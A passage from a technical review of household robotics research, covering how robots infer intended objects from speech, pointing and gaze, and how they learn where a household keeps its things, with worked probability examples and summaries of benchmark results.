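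In the bathing task, the younger adults' trust fell when the errors began, then recovered even though the errors continued. In the feeding task, it fell and did not recover. The older adults' trust didn't change significantly, and Wald and colleagues suggest that older adults judged the robot more on matters such as whether people would accept it or whether it would replace human company. However, the change in trust did not differ significantly between the age groups. When asked whether the robot had performed as expected, only four of the nine older adults mentioned an error in the feeding, compared with eight of the nine younger adults. Some of the older adults may have kept their trust because they didn't notice anything wrong.

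Everyone in that study knew what the robot was trying to do and wanted it done. Someone whose robot has thrown out a letter may instead wonder what it will throw out next. Their trust could fall further, but neither experiment tested this.

In interviews with Stiber and colleagues, nine participants wanted the robot to take less initiative in dealing with errors when the stakes were high, the repair was complicated or the task naturally involved the user. Some suggested that it should ask for help or explain its plan first. This is a reason for caution about unrequested help in general, but the participants were discussing a robot that corrects its own mistakes, not one that takes on tasks nobody requested.

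### From a short session to a shared home

A literal robot controlled by an operator fails in the same way every time, which is why the diner could find a phrase that worked and use it again. People may find it much harder to adapt to a robot that understands "It's a bit dark in here" on Monday and ignores it on Tuesday. In this respect, laboratory studies probably make living with a robot that misreads people look easier than it would be.

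The sessions were also short. Zhang and colleagues' lasted about an hour, including questionnaires and an interview, and most of their participants were students. Such sessions provide reasonable evidence of how people talk to an unfamiliar robot, which will always matter in a home that has visitors. They provide much weaker evidence of how an owner would talk to a robot after six months, when the owner might have settled on a few reliable commands or come to rely on half-sentences that only this robot could follow.

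The participants also had little at stake, because the researchers supplied the goals and the materials. In a further experiment, a hidden operator could make the robot sometimes act on a plausible but wrong guess, perhaps with objects that participants had brought or made. Researchers could then compare people's reactions with their reactions to a robot that always waits for a command. Without that comparison, designers who set penalties for acting wrongly and for failing to act are still guessing how much people mind each mistake.

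## Experiments on identifying the intended object from pointing, gaze and context

A hidden operator who hears "And the last one please" can look at the participant to see what they mean, but an autonomous robot has to get that information from its sensors. *HEIR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a glasses case and a bottle of water were on the same table and the participant said, "Bring me that thing." Without gaze information, the robot picked up the wrong object.

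"That thing" fits almost anything, so the robot needs other evidence, such as a pointing arm, a glance or the situation. Bayes' rule combines them, much as CLIPS combined words and actions:

P(*o* | *c*, *u*, *g*) ∝ P(*o* | *c*) × P(*u* | *o*) × P(*g* | *o*)

Here *o* is an object the person might mean, *c* is the situation, *u* is what they said and *g* is their gesture. The first factor is the prior, and the other two are the probabilities that someone who wanted *o* would say these words and make this gesture. *LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) scores the gesture with exp(−θ²/2σ²), where θ is the angle between the pointing direction and the object, and σ measures how imprecise pointing is. An object exactly in the pointing direction scores 1, and the score falls as the angle grows.

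Suppose the participant has just come in from a run, so the robot starts with a probability of 0.6 for the bottle and 0.4 for the glasses case. The participant's arm points 5° away from the case and 15° away from the bottle, and σ is 10°. The words fit both objects equally well, so they count as 1 for each.

| | Glasses case | Bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Words ("that thing") | 1 | 1 |
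| Pointing | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Probability | 0.64 | 0.36 |

If the participant had said "that bottle" instead, and those words were 18 times as likely from someone who meant the bottle as from someone who meant the case, the probability that the participant meant the bottle would be 0.91 despite the pointing.

Gaze can be added in the same way. If the participant is also looking at the case, and this is three times as likely when they want the case, its probability rises from 0.64 to 0.84. But multiplying the factors assumes that the cues are independent once the intended object is fixed, and people tend to look where they point. If the glance adds no information beyond the pointing, the probability should stay at 0.64. He and colleagues acknowledge that their system ignores such connections, but it raises each factor to a power, so a designer can give a cue less weight.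 With a power of 0.5 on gaze, the probability of the case would be 0.76.

As with the loose sheet of paper, a probability high enough to fetch an object would be far too low to act on "Throw that thing away."

### Measuring where an arm points

A system that tracks the body through a camera usually draws the pointing line through two points on the body, such as the eye and the wrist or the elbow and the wrist. A line along the finger could be more precise, but cameras lose track of fingers more easily when the hand moves or is partly hidden. A study by He and colleagues compared several lines on a public collection of 4,221 examples of people pointing at things and describing them. It also tested a cone whose direction is the average of the eye, shoulder and elbow lines.

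| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Eye to wrist | 24.4° |
| Nose to wrist | 23.2° |
| Elbow to wrist | 20.2° |
| Shoulder to wrist | 17.0° |
| Cone | 14.4° |

No single line shows where everyone is pointing, because some people extend the whole arm, others line up their hand with their eyes, and others lift only a forearm. The elbow line was often the most accurate for low targets but tended to overshoot high ones. Averaging helps, but an error of 14.4° still puts the estimate off by 26 cm at one meter and 77 cm at three.

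*Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sassali and Pieters, 2025) reports much smaller errors at a table. The system finds the shoulder and wrist with a depth camera and extends the line through them to the tabletop. Over ten targets, the average error was 3.0 to 3.3 cm for the right hand and 6.4 to 6.7 cm for the left. All the gestures came from one right-handed person, so other people's errors could be quite different.

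The system tended to overshoot the targets farthest from the user. Distant targets are harder because the pointing line meets the table at a shallower angle. If the shoulder is 50 cm above the table, raising the line by 2° makes it meet the table about 4 cm farther away for a target at 50 cm and about 9 cm farther away for one at a meter.

Systems that interpret pointing start to confuse objects when the gap between them is close to the size of the pointing error. Sassali and Pieters put four bolts at the corners of a square and had the tester point at each one ten times. With the bolts at least 20 cm apart, the system always chose correctly. For the two bolts that gave the fairest test of the right hand, it made no mistakes down to 6 cm, but did worse at 4 and 2 cm. Some of the left hand's successes were luck, because its overshoot happened to favor two of the bolts, which the system chose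 correctly even at 2 cm.

Spoken descriptions helped most when pointing alone was least successful. The tester used the system to direct a robot arm to sort large and small bolts about 10 cm apart. Saying "big bolt" or "small bolt" before pointing raised the picking success rate from 43.8% to 68.8% with the left hand, but only from 81.3% to 84.4% with the right. These figures include some failures to recognize or grasp a bolt, and the task became easier as the table emptied.

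A vision-language model can also work directly from the image, without anyone choosing a line. *Beyond Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on first-person pictures of a hand pointing at something, paired with vague phrases such as "this object." Nearly two-thirds of the pictures contain at least two objects of the same kind, and the target is substantially hidden in 42.5%. On real photographs, the best existing model located the target in 70% of cases, by a standard measure of overlap, compared with 92% for people. Having the model first work out the pointing direction and then check the objects along it raised its score to 82%.

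### Searching for an object out of view

An owner may also point toward a shelf the robot can't see. In LEGS-POMDP, the robot is uncertain about both which object the person means and where it is. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model for planning when part of the situation is hidden. The robot keeps a probability for each place the target might be and updates them using the person's words, their pointing and its own camera. It can move, look again or declare that it has found the target. A correct declaration earns a reward and each move or look incurs a small penalty, so the robot has a reason to keep searching only while more certainty is worth the penalty.

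Earlier researchers used social feedback to reduce misinterpretations when robots fetch objects. According to He and colleagues, previous POMDP systems for finding objects relied mostly on language and rarely treated gestures as uncertain evidence.

He and colleagues tested their system in simulated grids of up to 20 by 20 squares, with obstacles and distracting objects. The program supplied the words and gestures, so no people took part.

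| Information from the person | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Pointing only | 62% |
| Words only | 71% |
| Words and pointing | 89% |
| Wrong pointing | 17% |
| Wrong words | 9% |
| Conflicting words and pointing | 2% |

A wrong cue was much worse than no cue, because the robot treated it as evidence and searched in the wrong place. This is over-inference caused by bad input, and the usual calculation can hide it. Suppose the person with the glasses case and the bottle says "that bottle" while pointing straight at the case, 30° from the bottle. If "that bottle" has a probability of 0.9 for the bottle and 0.05 for the case, multiplying by the pointing probabilities gives 0.006 for the bottle and 0.020 for the case. Dividing by their total makes the case 77% likely, which looks fairly confident. But the total is only 0.026, compared with 0.54 if the person had pointed straight at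 the bottle. A robot that checked the total before dividing could detect that neither object explains the evidence well and ask what the person meant, although LEGS-POMDP has no action for asking.

The researchers also ran the system on Spot, the four-legged robot, with five objects that included three identical red cups. The robot stayed in place and took ten looks. Its uncertainty fell by 60.8% with words and pointing, 40.6% with pointing alone, 34.2% with words alone and 30.1% with only its camera. Pointing probably helped more than words here because a simple description can't distinguish identical cups. They then demonstrated a complete search on the robot but don't give a success rate.

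### Reading a person's gaze

Unlike pointing, looking at something is mostly not deliberate. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments showing that people's eyes settle on an object before their hand starts to move. A robot can therefore use gaze to infer what somebody wants very early, with no extra effort from them. But people also look at things they don't want, and a camera's estimate of where they are looking can easily land on a neighboring object. *Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (Chen, Avula and colleagues, 2025) deals with the second problem by spreading each estimate over a patch of the image, so that objects near the estimated point also get some probability.

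*SemanticScanpath* (Menendez, Gienger and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole sequence of glances. The system writes down which objects a person looked at during a request, and for how long, and gives this to a language model along with the person's words. Seven coworkers each made six scripted requests, three at each of two tables holding five objects. The researchers then mixed the recordings to create 343 conversations per table.

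Across the six requests, the language model identified the right objects 85% of the time on average, compared with 18% when it had only the words and a list of objects on the table. For "Could you use this glass?", accuracy rose from 18.1% to 100%. For "Can I also have some sugar?", it rose from 0% to 56.3%. That request was harder because the sugar was in a small bowl and the robot couldn't see what was inside. Gaze mattered less when the intended object was clear from the conversation. Someone who said they were preparing cereal and then asked for "that bottle" probably wanted the milk rather than the orange juice, and the model got this right 77.6% of the time without gaze.

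The length of the glances mattered more than their order. Leaving out the durations lowered the average accuracy to 72%, while shuffling the glances lowered it only to 84%. This makes sense if people tend to look longer at the thing they want than at other things.

However, the experiment made gaze look more reliable than it would be at home. Menendez and colleagues told participants to look at the relevant objects, and had them repeat the request if the target didn't appear in the gaze record. The system also inferred gaze from the direction of the head, and participants first practiced by pointing their noses at objects. The hundreds of conversations came from only seven people. Accuracy on one request was 85.7%, or six-sevenths, as it would be if one person's recording always failed.

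Zuo and colleagues tested gaze as a way to indicate a target object to a physical robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid controlled by a vision-language-action policy. The user wears camera glasses and says a keyword while looking at the target. The system outlines the object in the glasses' image, finds the best match in the robot's image, and tracks it, so the user can look away. The matching relies on visual similarity, so it may be less dependable when objects look the same, such as two identical mugs.

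The robot did 15 tasks, such as handing over a particular cup or grasping a hammer by its handle, with 50 trials each. It chose the intended object or part in 88.8% of trials and completed the task in 83.5%. On the ten tasks that required only the right object, it chose correctly in 93.0% of trials. The best alternative method, which used a written description to mark the object in the image, was correct in 68.0%.

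These alternatives received the most specific description available, such as "the red patterned cup with white lid", while the gaze system received only a general instruction to use the outlined object. The comparison shows that a deliberate look worked better than a detailed description for these policies. It doesn't measure how well a robot could interpret ordinary glances, because the keyword marked which glance mattered. When the user changed the target after the robot had started moving, the gaze system succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, and the alternatives in 4 and 5.

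HEIR tested gaze on more natural requests. Seventeen participants wore eye-tracking glasses and asked for help around a staged home in their own words, while an operator controlled the robot. Zhang and colleagues then measured how often a vision-language model correctly identified where the requested objects were.

| Information given to the model | Correct locations |
|---|---|
| Words only | 20.5% |
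| Words and robot's cameras | 54.9% |
| Words, robot's cameras and person's view | 71.1% |
| All of these, with the person's gaze marked | 77.7% |

The person's view helped more than the exact direction of their eyes, perhaps because people usually turn toward what they are talking about. But gaze still helped, because accuracy fell to 71.4% when the researchers marked the center of the person's view instead of their real gaze. Three other models were also more accurate with real gaze than with the center mark, by 1.8 to 9.2 percentage points.

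The researchers saw similar differences on the physical robot. In one case, the robot was facing away from the furniture when the participant said, "bring me the doll." One doll was on the sofa and another was on a cabinet, and the participant meant the one on the sofa. In six trials without gaze, the system chose the sofa four times and the cabinet twice. With gaze, it consistently chose the sofa, and the robot fetched the doll. In another case, the participant asked for the bottle on the desk, but without the participant's view the system kept choosing one on a nearer coffee table. The request was clear, so the participant's view apparently made up for the system's failure to connect "desk" with the right piece of furniture.

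These were a few selected cases. Across 27 complete requests on the robot, with the person's view and gaze available, the whole system succeeded five times (18.5%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to errors building up across perception, planning and movement, so the robot can fail even when it knows which object the person wants.

### "The heated one" and other clues from conversation

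Sometimes a person's earlier words identify the object better than their actions do. In one example from *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025), a user talks about a potato and then calls it "the heated one," but the robot's planner chooses a plate. The benchmark has 2,700 simulated household instructions, each following a conversation written by a language model. It replaces clear names with vaguer expressions in stages.

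One planner, based on the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded in 46.9% of tasks when the objects had clear names. Its success rate fell to 30.1% when only the final instruction was vague, and to 22.1% when most of the conversation was vague too. Failures to identify the right object rose from 22.6% of all tasks to 53.9%. The model could often identify what "the heated one" referred to when asked directly, but failed to do so while also writing a plan.

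Jiang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite the request in clear words before planning. Similarly, models in HandMeThat did better when they identified the task before choosing actions. Rewriting raised success by 7.2 percentage points when most of the conversation was vague, but by 12.1 points when every object already had a clear name, so much of the benefit seems to come from removing distracting conversation. Deleting the conversation helped almost as much as rewriting when names were clear, but at the vaguest level the planner then succeeded only 9.4% of the time. The study mainly tested small models that could run on a robot, and larger models may handle these references better.

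A request may also name no object at all. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *PROGrasp*, studied requests such as "I am thirsty", where several things in view could meet the need. Their system marks the possible objects, picks one and asks about it, for example, "Should I get a banana?" It then chooses the object *r* with the highest score:

P(answer | *r*, question)^λ × P(*r* | conversation)^(1−λ)

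The first factor is the probability that somebody who wanted *r* would give this answer. The second is how well *r* fits the conversation so far, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The answer "No, something salty" is likely from somebody who wanted crackers and unlikely from somebody who wanted an apple, so the robot can learn from more than the "no." As in the rational speech act model, the robot compares what people with different wishes would say.

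Kang and colleagues trained the system on 400 images and conversations between pairs of people. They report a 35% improvement in finding the target over simpler systems, and a 17% improvement in grasping it with a real robot arm. But people who express a need don't always want an object from the table; someone who says "I am thirsty" while walking to the fridge may not want the robot to bring anything.

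### Cues that are missing or belong to someone else

In almost all these experiments, one person makes a request and the robot knows who that person is. At a family dinner, one person may ask for "that" while another points at the salad and a third looks at the bread. The robot would have to match each gesture or glance to the right person before combining the cues. Sassali and Pieters say that their system isn't robust when the camera detects several bodies. Even with one person, when the left arm crossed in front of the right, the system sometimes misplaced the right wrist and detected a pointing gesture that the person hadn't made.

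Furniture can also hide an arm, and the robot can't see an owner who calls from the next room. Glasses with a camera avoid some of these problems because they move with the wearer, but Zuo and colleagues note that their system can become unstable when objects block the view, the head moves quickly, or the person and the robot see the scene from very different angles. The owner also has to be wearing the glasses when they want something, which is inconvenient for small requests. Menendez and colleagues instead tracked the head with an external camera. Chen and colleagues used a camera above a monitor that showed the robot's view, but this ties the user to a screen and requires measuring each person's eye position first.

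A harder problem is that people often look at something other than what they want. A cook chopping onions may ask for "the big bowl" without looking up. The robot could infer from the cook's gaze that they are cooking, but not that they want the onions or something near them. Menendez and colleagues repeated requests when the target was missing from the gaze record, Zuo and colleagues used a keyword, and HEIR's participants looked at the relevant objects and places while they spoke. None of these studies shows how often people asking for things at home look at what they mean, so designers have little basis for choosing how much weight to give gaze.

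A robot that tracks pointing and gaze perfectly may still not know which object the person wants. If the owner looks at two identical mugs side by side, the right one may depend on whose mug it is, and a name like "Grandpa's bowl" doesn't help a robot that hasn't learned which bowl that is.

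## Learning where a household keeps its things

A robot that knows the owner wants the mugs put away still needs to know where they go. It can learn this from how the home is already arranged or from surveys of where other people keep their things, though surveys help only to the extent that people agree.

### How far people agree

In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 63 people arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. For each pair of people, the researchers divided the number of placements the two shared by the total number of distinct placements they made between them. The average score was 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. With ten objects in a room, two people would score roughly this if they agreed on five objects in the kitchen and three or four in the living room.

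Participants also rated how much four considerations had guided them:

- practicality, or putting things where they fit the room
- habit, or keeping often-used things within reach
- semantic fit, or keeping things together if people use them together
- common sense, or putting things where most people would look for them

People who reported more attention to practicality or semantic fit were more satisfied with their layouts. An increase of one standard deviation in either rating roughly tripled the odds of a higher satisfaction rating. The same increase multiplied the odds by 1.9 for habit and by 1.6 for common sense, though the result for common sense could have been due to chance. Fashae and colleagues suggest that people mostly use common sense to rule out options, such as storing cleaning chemicals with food, and use the other considerations to choose among the rest.

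The researchers then gave a planner four participants' ratings and had it arrange the same rooms. It put between 40% and 90% of the objects where the participant had put them. It did worst for somebody who had rated all four considerations equally, and in both living rooms it put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl. A test on four hand-picked people can't show how well this works in general, but knowing somebody's priorities clearly isn't enough to predict where they would put every object.

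Some systems rely only on ideas that people share about where things belong. *Housekeep* (2022) is a benchmark in which a robot must find and move misplaced objects in a simulated home without explicit instructions. It is built from people's judgments about where objects go in tidy and untidy houses. A system that used a language model for common sense could handle objects it hadn't seen before, but its success rate over whole episodes was low. The researchers thought recognizing misplaced objects more accurately would help a lot.

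Shared knowledge works better for some objects than for others. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people where they kept 15 common objects and how fixed each object's place was, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Toothbrushes, dish soap, pillows and blankets averaged at least 4.3. Mugs were in the middle, and chargers were among the least fixed.

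Their system, PerSim, helps a robot search for an object by combining two predictions of which room it is in. One is based on what people do on average, and the other on the resident's answers to a short personality questionnaire. PerSim uses only the average prediction for objects rated 4.3 or higher and only the personal prediction for those rated 3.8 or lower. Between those ratings, the balance shifts gradually, so the two predictions count equally for an object rated 4.05. The table shows how often each prediction was right in simulated homes.

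| How fixed the object's place is | Average of all people | Personal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Most fixed | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| In between | 52.1% | 54.3% |
| Least fixed | 47.8% | 61.0% |

A language model trained on the survey answers generated the residents' behavior in these homes. Real people were less impressed by the personal predictions. In blind comparisons with the average prediction, excluding ties, they chose the personal one 28.4% of the time for the most fixed objects and 36.3% for the least fixed. The increase supports personalizing predictions for only some objects. But people still usually preferred the average prediction, even for the least fixed objects, so a personality score is probably a poor substitute for seeing where a household leaves things like its chargers.

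PerSim also predicts where to look for an object, which may differ from where to put it. For example, a mug may often be in the bedroom only because somebody keeps forgetting to take it back.

### Three ways to put away a jar of honey

Suppose a kitchen cupboard has tea, coffee and sugar on the top shelf and flour and rice on the shelf below. A robot unpacking the shopping has to find a place for a jar of honey, which the household hasn't bought before.

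**Collaborative filtering** predicts one person's preferences from those of people with similar tastes, as film recommendation services do. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, applied it to groceries. They asked 1,284 people whether they would keep various pairs of items on the same shelf and collected 37,597 answers. Of these, 47.9% were "no" (scored as 0), 29.2% "maybe" (0.5) and 22.9% "yes" (1). People were split on many pairs.

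The method predicts a household's rating, *r*, for a pair of items:

*r* = μ + b(pair) + b(household) + *s* · *t*

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b(pair) is how far this pair's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and b(household) is the same for this household's ratings. The last term captures taste. The numbers in *s* describe the pair, those in *t* describe the household, and the program learns both by fitting the known ratings. Nobody tells it what the numbers mean, but one of them might reflect a preference for storing things together if they are used together.

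Abdo and colleagues found that people tended to rate coffee with honey much as they rated tea with sugar. The robot can use this similarity to predict where the honey goes, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose *s* and *t* are single numbers and b(household) is ignored. The average rating is 0.5 for tea with sugar and 0.35 for coffee with honey, and *s* is 0.5 for both pairs. In this cupboard tea and sugar share a shelf, which counts as a rating of 1, so 1 = 0.5 + 0.5*t* and *t* = 1. The predicted rating for coffee with honey is then 0.35 + 0.5 = 0.85, so the honey should go on the top shelf. If the sugar had been with the flour, *t* would be −1 and the prediction −0.15, so the robot should keep the honey away from the coffee.

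The real method uses three taste numbers and every pair the robot has seen, and it penalizes extreme values. It then has to use the ratings to assign items to shelves, but the ratings sometimes conflict. For example, someone may want pasta stored with rice and with tomato sauce, but not want rice stored with tomato sauce. The program treats each rating as the strength of a link between two items and looks for the grouping that breaks links with the least total strength.

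With 12 known ratings per person, the method predicted 64.6% of the other answers exactly, compared with 49.8% for a method that predicted the average answer for everyone. Both methods confused "yes" with "no" in only about 2.5% of predictions. Most of the gain therefore came from recognizing when a person had a definite view about a pair on which people disagreed.

Even with a person's ratings for every pair of items, a program may not arrange a cupboard the way that person wants. In another test, 16 people rated all 55 pairs of 11 items, so the program arranged the items without having to predict any ratings. Five of the 16 accepted the arrangement unchanged, and on average people moved two items.

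A **user-style vector** is a short list of numbers that summarizes how somebody arranges things. In *My House, My Rules*, Kapelyukh and Johns (2021) trained a neural network called NeatNet to produce one from an example arrangement. One part of the network compresses the name and position of every object into the vector. Another part uses the vector to predict where that person would put each object in a given list. Training adjusts both parts to reproduce the positions people chose. Because the vector is so short, the network has to use it for traits that affect many objects at once, such as left-handedness.

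NeatNet predicts exact positions, so in the honey example it could learn whether this household puts small jars in front of tall ones. It represents each object by numbers derived from how people use its name in text, so it could find a place in a cupboard for honey even if it had never seen honey before. Kapelyukh and Johns tested it on a dining table, a desk and some colored shapes, but not on cupboards. They had 75 people arrange these scenes in a simulator and kept eight people's arrangements for testing.

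Those eight rated the tidiness of scenes they had already arranged, giving NeatNet's versions an average of 8.8 out of 10 and their own 8.5. Their own arrangements had small misalignments that the network smoothed out. When the researchers hid one item on the dining table, NeatNet's average error in placing it was 2.6 cm, compared with 10.4 cm for the average position across all the training users. For forks, the errors were 1.2 and 15.1 cm. But for plates the average position was slightly more accurate, at 1.6 cm against 2.0 cm, presumably because nearly everybody puts the plate in the same place. This fits PerSim's rule of personalizing only where people differ.

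**Summarizing examples into a rule** needs no survey of other households. In *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023), the user types a few examples, and a language model writes a general rule that fits them. For the cupboard, it might write "Put things for hot drinks on the top shelf and cooking ingredients on the lower shelf." The model then uses the rule to choose one of the available places for each new object.

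The wording of the rule can determine where the honey goes. It goes on the top shelf if the model classes it as something to stir into tea, and below if the model classes it as an ingredient. But the owner can read the rule and change it, which isn't possible with a list of numbers. Wu and colleagues found that the most common kind of bad summary was a list of the examples. A robot can't use a rule such as "Put tea, coffee and sugar on the top shelf" to work out where honey belongs.

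In 96 written scenarios, TidyBot's method, in which a model writes a rule from examples, chose the right place for 91.2% of 672 new objects. Accuracy was 78.5% when the model worked directly from the examples without writing a rule, 45.6% when it had no examples, and 97.5% when a person wrote the rules. The physical robot correctly put away 85.0% of 240 objects. Once it had categorized an object, it always chose the right place for that category, so the failures came from finding, recognizing and handling objects.

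The language model was a version of GPT-3, so these figures are dated. The scenarios were also unusually orderly. Each one followed a consistent rule, such as keeping winter clothes apart from summer clothes, while real cupboards often have a shelf whose contents follow no rule. The user's examples also included two objects from every place.

### Deciding not to place an object

Later systems used more evidence. APRICOT asks the user about ambiguous preferences, and ContextSortLM combines a user's past arrangements with the objects already in place. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) point out that these systems generally assume every object belongs somewhere in the scene. Their system, APOLLO, can leave an object unplaced.

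APOLLO starts with a small model that learns from five past arrangements of one user's room. It uses no data from other people and runs on an ordinary processor. For training, the program removes up to six objects from a past arrangement at a time, and the model learns to put them back. It scores each surface *s* for an object *x*:

score(*x*, *s*) = E(*x*) · *v*(*s*) + *b*(*s*)

E(*x*) is a list of 32 learned numbers for the object, and *b*(*s*) is a learned preference for or against the surface in general. The list *v*(*s*) describes the surface as it is now, combining the surface's own learned numbers, the average of the numbers for the objects already there, and a summary of the whole room, which is given a variable weight. If honey was next to tea in earlier arrangements, a shelf with tea on it tends to score well for honey. The model treats "unplaced" as one more surface and converts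 all the scores into probabilities.

APOLLO then compares the two highest probabilities. If they are too close, it uses a language model to decide about that object. Suppose the honey gets 0.42 for the top shelf, 0.39 for the lower shelf and 0.19 for "unplaced". The gap is 0.03, below the threshold of 0.05 that Collin and Ayub used for whole rooms, so APOLLO uses the language model. If "unplaced" had 0.60 and the top shelf 0.25, APOLLO would leave the honey in the shopping bag without using the language model.

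The researchers used two benchmarks. PARSEC has 3,507 scenarios based on the arrangements of 72 users. Each scenario has one piece of furniture, and every object has a place. APOR, which the researchers created, has whole rooms with three to six pieces of furniture, and some objects should stay unplaced. For APOR, a language model played 30 imaginary users with ten styles of organizing, such as displaying almost everything, keeping things within easy reach or sorting strictly by category. It produced 900 arrangements of objects from a list of 581. To make unplaced objects less common, the researchers randomly removed 60% of the objects the model had left unplaced.

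The table shows the percentage of objects each method handled correctly. In PARSEC, TidyBot received one randomly chosen past arrangement, and APRICOT had no user to question.

| Method | PARSEC | APOR, all objects | APOR, objects to place | APOR, objects to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TidyBot | 44 | – | – | – |
| APRICOT | 53 | – | – | – |
| ContextSortLM | 59 | 25 | 30 | 22 |
| APOLLO's small model alone | 59 | 38 | 17 | 56 |
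| APOLLO | 61 | 39 | 25 | 47 |

On PARSEC, the small model did as well as ContextSortLM, and querying the language model for 23% of the objects added two points. On APOR, APOLLO queried it for 57% of the objects. This improved placement by eight points but made APOLLO nine points worse at leaving objects alone, so the overall score hardly changed. In the most complex rooms, APOLLO left alone only 38% of the objects it should have, compared with 57% for the small model.

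The small model's 56% overstates its ability. A robot that never moved anything would get 100% in that column and 0% in the one before it. Across the ten styles, about 30% of the objects belonged in the "unplaced" group, so that robot would score roughly 30% overall, more than ContextSortLM. In the style with the most unplaced objects, 72%, the small model scored 77%. It had learned something about which objects to leave, but part of its success came from leaving many of them.

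APOLLO correctly placed only a quarter of the objects that had a place, so it isn't ready to tidy a room unsupervised. Collin and Ayub present the results as a proof of concept and say that APOR can't replace tests with real users. No person confirmed that anyone would want the arrangements in APOR.

The gap between probabilities is also not enough to determine when the robot should hesitate, because a mistake with the loose sheet on the dining table would do far more harm than a mistake with a jar of honey.

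### What placement records can't reveal

All these methods learn from where things are, but people can put a thing in the same place for different reasons. If the flour is on the lower shelf because the bag is heavy, a large bottle of oil should probably go there too, but if it's there because that's the baking shelf, the vanilla should probably go there. One participant in Fashae and colleagues' study put several items on the coffee table because they didn't belong in the living room. A robot that saw only the result would learn that the coffee table was the right place for them.

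Participants also mentioned how things looked, other people in the home and their own height, which don't fit neatly into the four considerations. These reasons matter most when something changes. For example, a household with a toddler may keep scissors on a high shelf for years but no longer need to once the child is older.

Most records also treat a household as one person. Suppose one resident keeps the coffee with the tea and another keeps it with the flour, and the robot sees each arrangement half the time. On Abdo and colleagues' scale, the average rating for coffee with tea is 0.5, the same as "maybe", so two people with firm and opposite views look like one person who doesn't mind. To distinguish the two cases, the robot would need to know who had put the coffee away, and it still couldn't tell whose preference to follow. Collin and Ayub leave homes with several users to future work.

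A robot can deal with some changes by giving recent observations more weight. In *Enhancing Object Search in Indoor Spaces via Personalized Object-factored Ontologies*, Chikhalikar, Ravankar and colleagues (2025) had a robot learn where one home's objects tended to be over repeated visits. The robot combines its estimates from the last six visits, giving each 0.9 times the weight of the next. If each estimate were simply the place where the robot saw a phone that day, a new location would have 21% of the weight after one visit and 58% after three, so the robot would need three visits to favor it.

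Faster forgetting would help after the household reorganizes, but it would also make the robot mistake where the flour sits on a single baking day for its new home. The experiment didn't test this trade-off, because the researchers chose each visit's locations from probabilities that stayed the same throughout. The robot had to learn a stable habit from varied observations but never had to detect a change in habit.

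A mess may also be deliberate. Somebody may leave bills on the table as a reminder to pay them, or leave a half-finished jigsaw there until the weekend. In *TIDEE*, Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022) trained a system to recognize out-of-place objects in simulated rooms and find better places for them. They made the rooms untidy by dropping objects in random places or pushing them in random directions. People preferred the full system's results to those of simpler versions. But because none of the mess was deliberate, the test couldn't show whether the robot would put away something left out on purpose, such as a half-finished jigsaw.

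The system can also adjust to a spoken or written preference, such as "I want my alarm clock on the bed stand." Such an instruction specifies where a kind of object belongs. But the jigsaw's owner would have to think to tell the robot, before it started tidying, that the jigsaw should stay on the table for now even though it doesn't belong there.

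## Benchmarks of requests that imply more than they say

A robot that can't tell whether somebody left a jigsaw out on purpose can look at it more closely. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps. In their main example, somebody tells a robot to clean a desk that has a carefully built Lego sports car on it. Taking the car apart and putting the bricks away would satisfy the instruction, but most people would leave the car alone.

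### The Lego car and the used cup

A rule about kinds of object, such as "toys go in the toy box", treats the finished car and a pile of loose bricks the same way. The right action often depends on the state the object is in. For one cup, the choices in Kwon and colleagues' test were:

| State of the cup | Action |
|---|---|
| Clean and empty | Leave it |
| Holding a drink | Put it on a coaster |
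| Empty, with dried residue | Wash and dry it |
| Full of pens | Organize the pens |
| Chipped or cracked | Throw it away |

A robot that had learned only that cups go in the dishwasher would be right about one of the five.

The MessySurfaces dataset contains photographs that 51 people took of real cluttered surfaces. It covers 308 objects on 70 surfaces, including 45 office desks but only 4 dining tables. Each object has five close-up pictures and a view of the whole surface. For each object, a language model wrote five possible states, each with a matching action, and the majority choice of five people became the correct answer.

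The robot starts with a list of the objects. For each one, a language model generates possible ways to tidy it and a yes-or-no question that would help choose between them, such as whether a toy car is made of Lego. The model then picks the best camera angle, for example from above to see into a mug. The robot takes the picture, and a vision-language model answers the question. After up to five rounds, the language model picks an action.

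On average, this method was 12.9% more accurate than three simpler ones on the photographs, and 15% more accurate with a real robot arm. Most of the gain on the photographs came from a 27.7% advantage over a version that asked no questions. Its 6% advantage over a version that answered its questions from the original picture wasn't statistically significant. The robot test used just 11 objects, on two surfaces the researchers had arranged to make the right answers clear. The models were GPT-4 and InstructBLIP, an early vision-language model, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

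The human judges agreed with each other only 67% of the time, and a person who could see every photograph also missed some of the majority answers, partly because people have different ideas of what counts as dirty. A robot also can't tell from looking at a chipped mug whether its owner is fond of it. When the researchers added information about preferences to eight questions that both this person and the system had got wrong in the same way, accuracy improved by 86%.

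### A simulated week with the same people

*LUDIUS*, published in November 2026, tests current models on a much wider range of situations. The robotics company LUDO robotics built it with the game company Krafton. A vision-language model controls a household robot through six simulated weeks. Three weeks follow the ordinary lives of an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The other three focus on requests that affect several people, on safety, and on one family's customs at the Korean Lunar New Year.

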